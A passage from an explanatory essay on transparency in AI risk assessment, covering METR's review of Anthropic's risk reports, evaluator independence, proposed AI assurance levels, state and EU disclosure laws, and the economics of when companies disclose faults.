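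An outside verdict is a better substitute for evidence in some fields than in others. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established rules, and another competent auditor would usually reach the same result. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that research on losing control of AI has no such rules. Companies rarely make structured claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal view, therefore wants the evidence itself to be open.

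The November assessment supports her, because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When experts could interpret the same data differently, one team's interpretation is weaker evidence than a verdict on ordinary accounts. One remedy short of full publication is to show the material in confidence to a second evaluator or a regulator, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask for it.

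### How independent is the evaluator?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also acknowledges that companies it has assessed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have given it access and let it use their models for free.

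Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with the August report. That disagreement is good evidence that METR will contradict a company it evaluates. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return next year still has a reason to be gentle.

The terms of access have varied. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, although it did neither. For the November assessments, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic announced narrower rights for itself over METR's continuing work, in which six METR employees have company equipment and office space. Under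 the announced terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are considerably better, but Anthropic still grants them voluntarily.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such inspections routine. It defines auditing as outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously checking a company's practices and its safety and security claims. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because audits differ in how much they can establish.

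| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more internal information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
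| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

METR's November work resembles AAL-2 in its access to internal information, but it covered only one kind of risk. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor tried them. METR could therefore find differences between a public report and a private one, but would have had much more trouble detecting a company that falsified both.

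Brundage and colleagues also address Gyges's worries. Under their proposal, auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Audit findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public a summary or redacted version. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR and other organisations that assess AI, which stand to gain work from it, though that doesn't make its safeguards less sensible.

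### What the law requires

Laws can make disclosure less dependent on a company's goodwill. The four laws in the table differ in who receives the information and who can check it. The European rules cover all general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful, while the American laws apply mainly to the largest developers of advanced models.

| Law | Who receives what | Check | Status in December 2026 |
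|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The public: a summary of the training data. Firms that build on a model: its capabilities and limits. The EU's AI Office: technical documents on request, and incident reports for the most powerful models | The AI Office can demand information and test models, and the European Commission can fine companies | Duties began in August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |
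| California's SB 53 | The public: a safety framework and a report on each new model. The state: serious incidents, within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public: a safety framework. The state: serious incidents, within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
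| Illinois's SB 315 | Broadly similar disclosures | Annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the New York deadlines and fines. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. Until those audits start, the state laws rely mainly on officials and whistleblowers to discover when a company doesn't follow its published framework.

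The European approach gives the regulator more information than it gives the public. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Under the code, those with the most powerful models send the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. This lets the office examine details that would be unsafe or unfair to publish. California's law relies more on public documents but allows redactions to protect, for example, trade secrets and public safety. A company must describe and justify each redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the original for five years. METR did something similar when it listed the evidence it could not discuss.

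California can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The rule may discourage firm commitments, since a company that promises to "consider" a pause is safer from a fine than one that promises to pause. Auditors could counter this only if they judged the framework's content as well as the company's compliance with it.

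The purchasing manager would learn little about drug doses from any of this. The state laws mainly concern catastrophes. The European rule that developers must inform firms that build on their models is more useful to her supplier, which could pass on what it learns. She still needs a contract and a local test for her own patients.

### When candour costs trust

Honest disclosure can make people trust the discloser less. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, judged others who did or did not reveal that they had used AI in their work. Those who admitted using AI were trusted less, apparently because their work seemed less legitimate. This happened however the disclosure was worded, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory, though trust fell less among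 people with favourable attitudes to technology. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the person admitted it.

These experiments concern people who use AI, such as a teacher who marks essays with it, so they don't show that a company loses trust by reporting its model's faults. They also don't show that the loss of trust was a mistake. If AI marks essays worse than the teacher does, students should trust the marks less, and O'Neill would count that as a success for disclosure.

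Still, the results suggest when a self-interested company will be candid. Let $d$ be the trust it loses by admitting a fault, $e$ the larger loss if someone else exposes it, and $q$ the chance of exposure. Silence costs $qe$ on average, so candour pays only if

$$q > \frac{d}{e}$$

If exposure hurts a company twice as much as an admission, the company gains by staying silent about any fault that has less than a 50% chance of coming out. Audits and protection for whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure, $q$, and fines raise the loss from it, $e$. A disclosure law also helps because an honest company no longer loses customers to a rival that is allowed to keep quiet, though each company may still lose some trust when it reports a fault.

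In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed a more optimistic argument for voluntary disclosure. Suppose five companies have models with error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and buyers can verify any figure a company publishes. If buyers assume that a silent company is average, at 3%, the two best companies will publish. The average of the silent companies is then 4%, so the company at 3% publishes too, followed by the one at 4%. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

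Developers are under pressure to disclose bad results only if buyers can verify the figures and treat silence as bad news. In experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), people were not suspicious enough of missing information, so those with bad information could profit by withholding it. A general chatbot also has thousands of possible faults, and few buyers would notice that a company had omitted one. A hospital can restore some of this pressure by sending every supplier the same list of questions and treating a blank as the worst possible answer.
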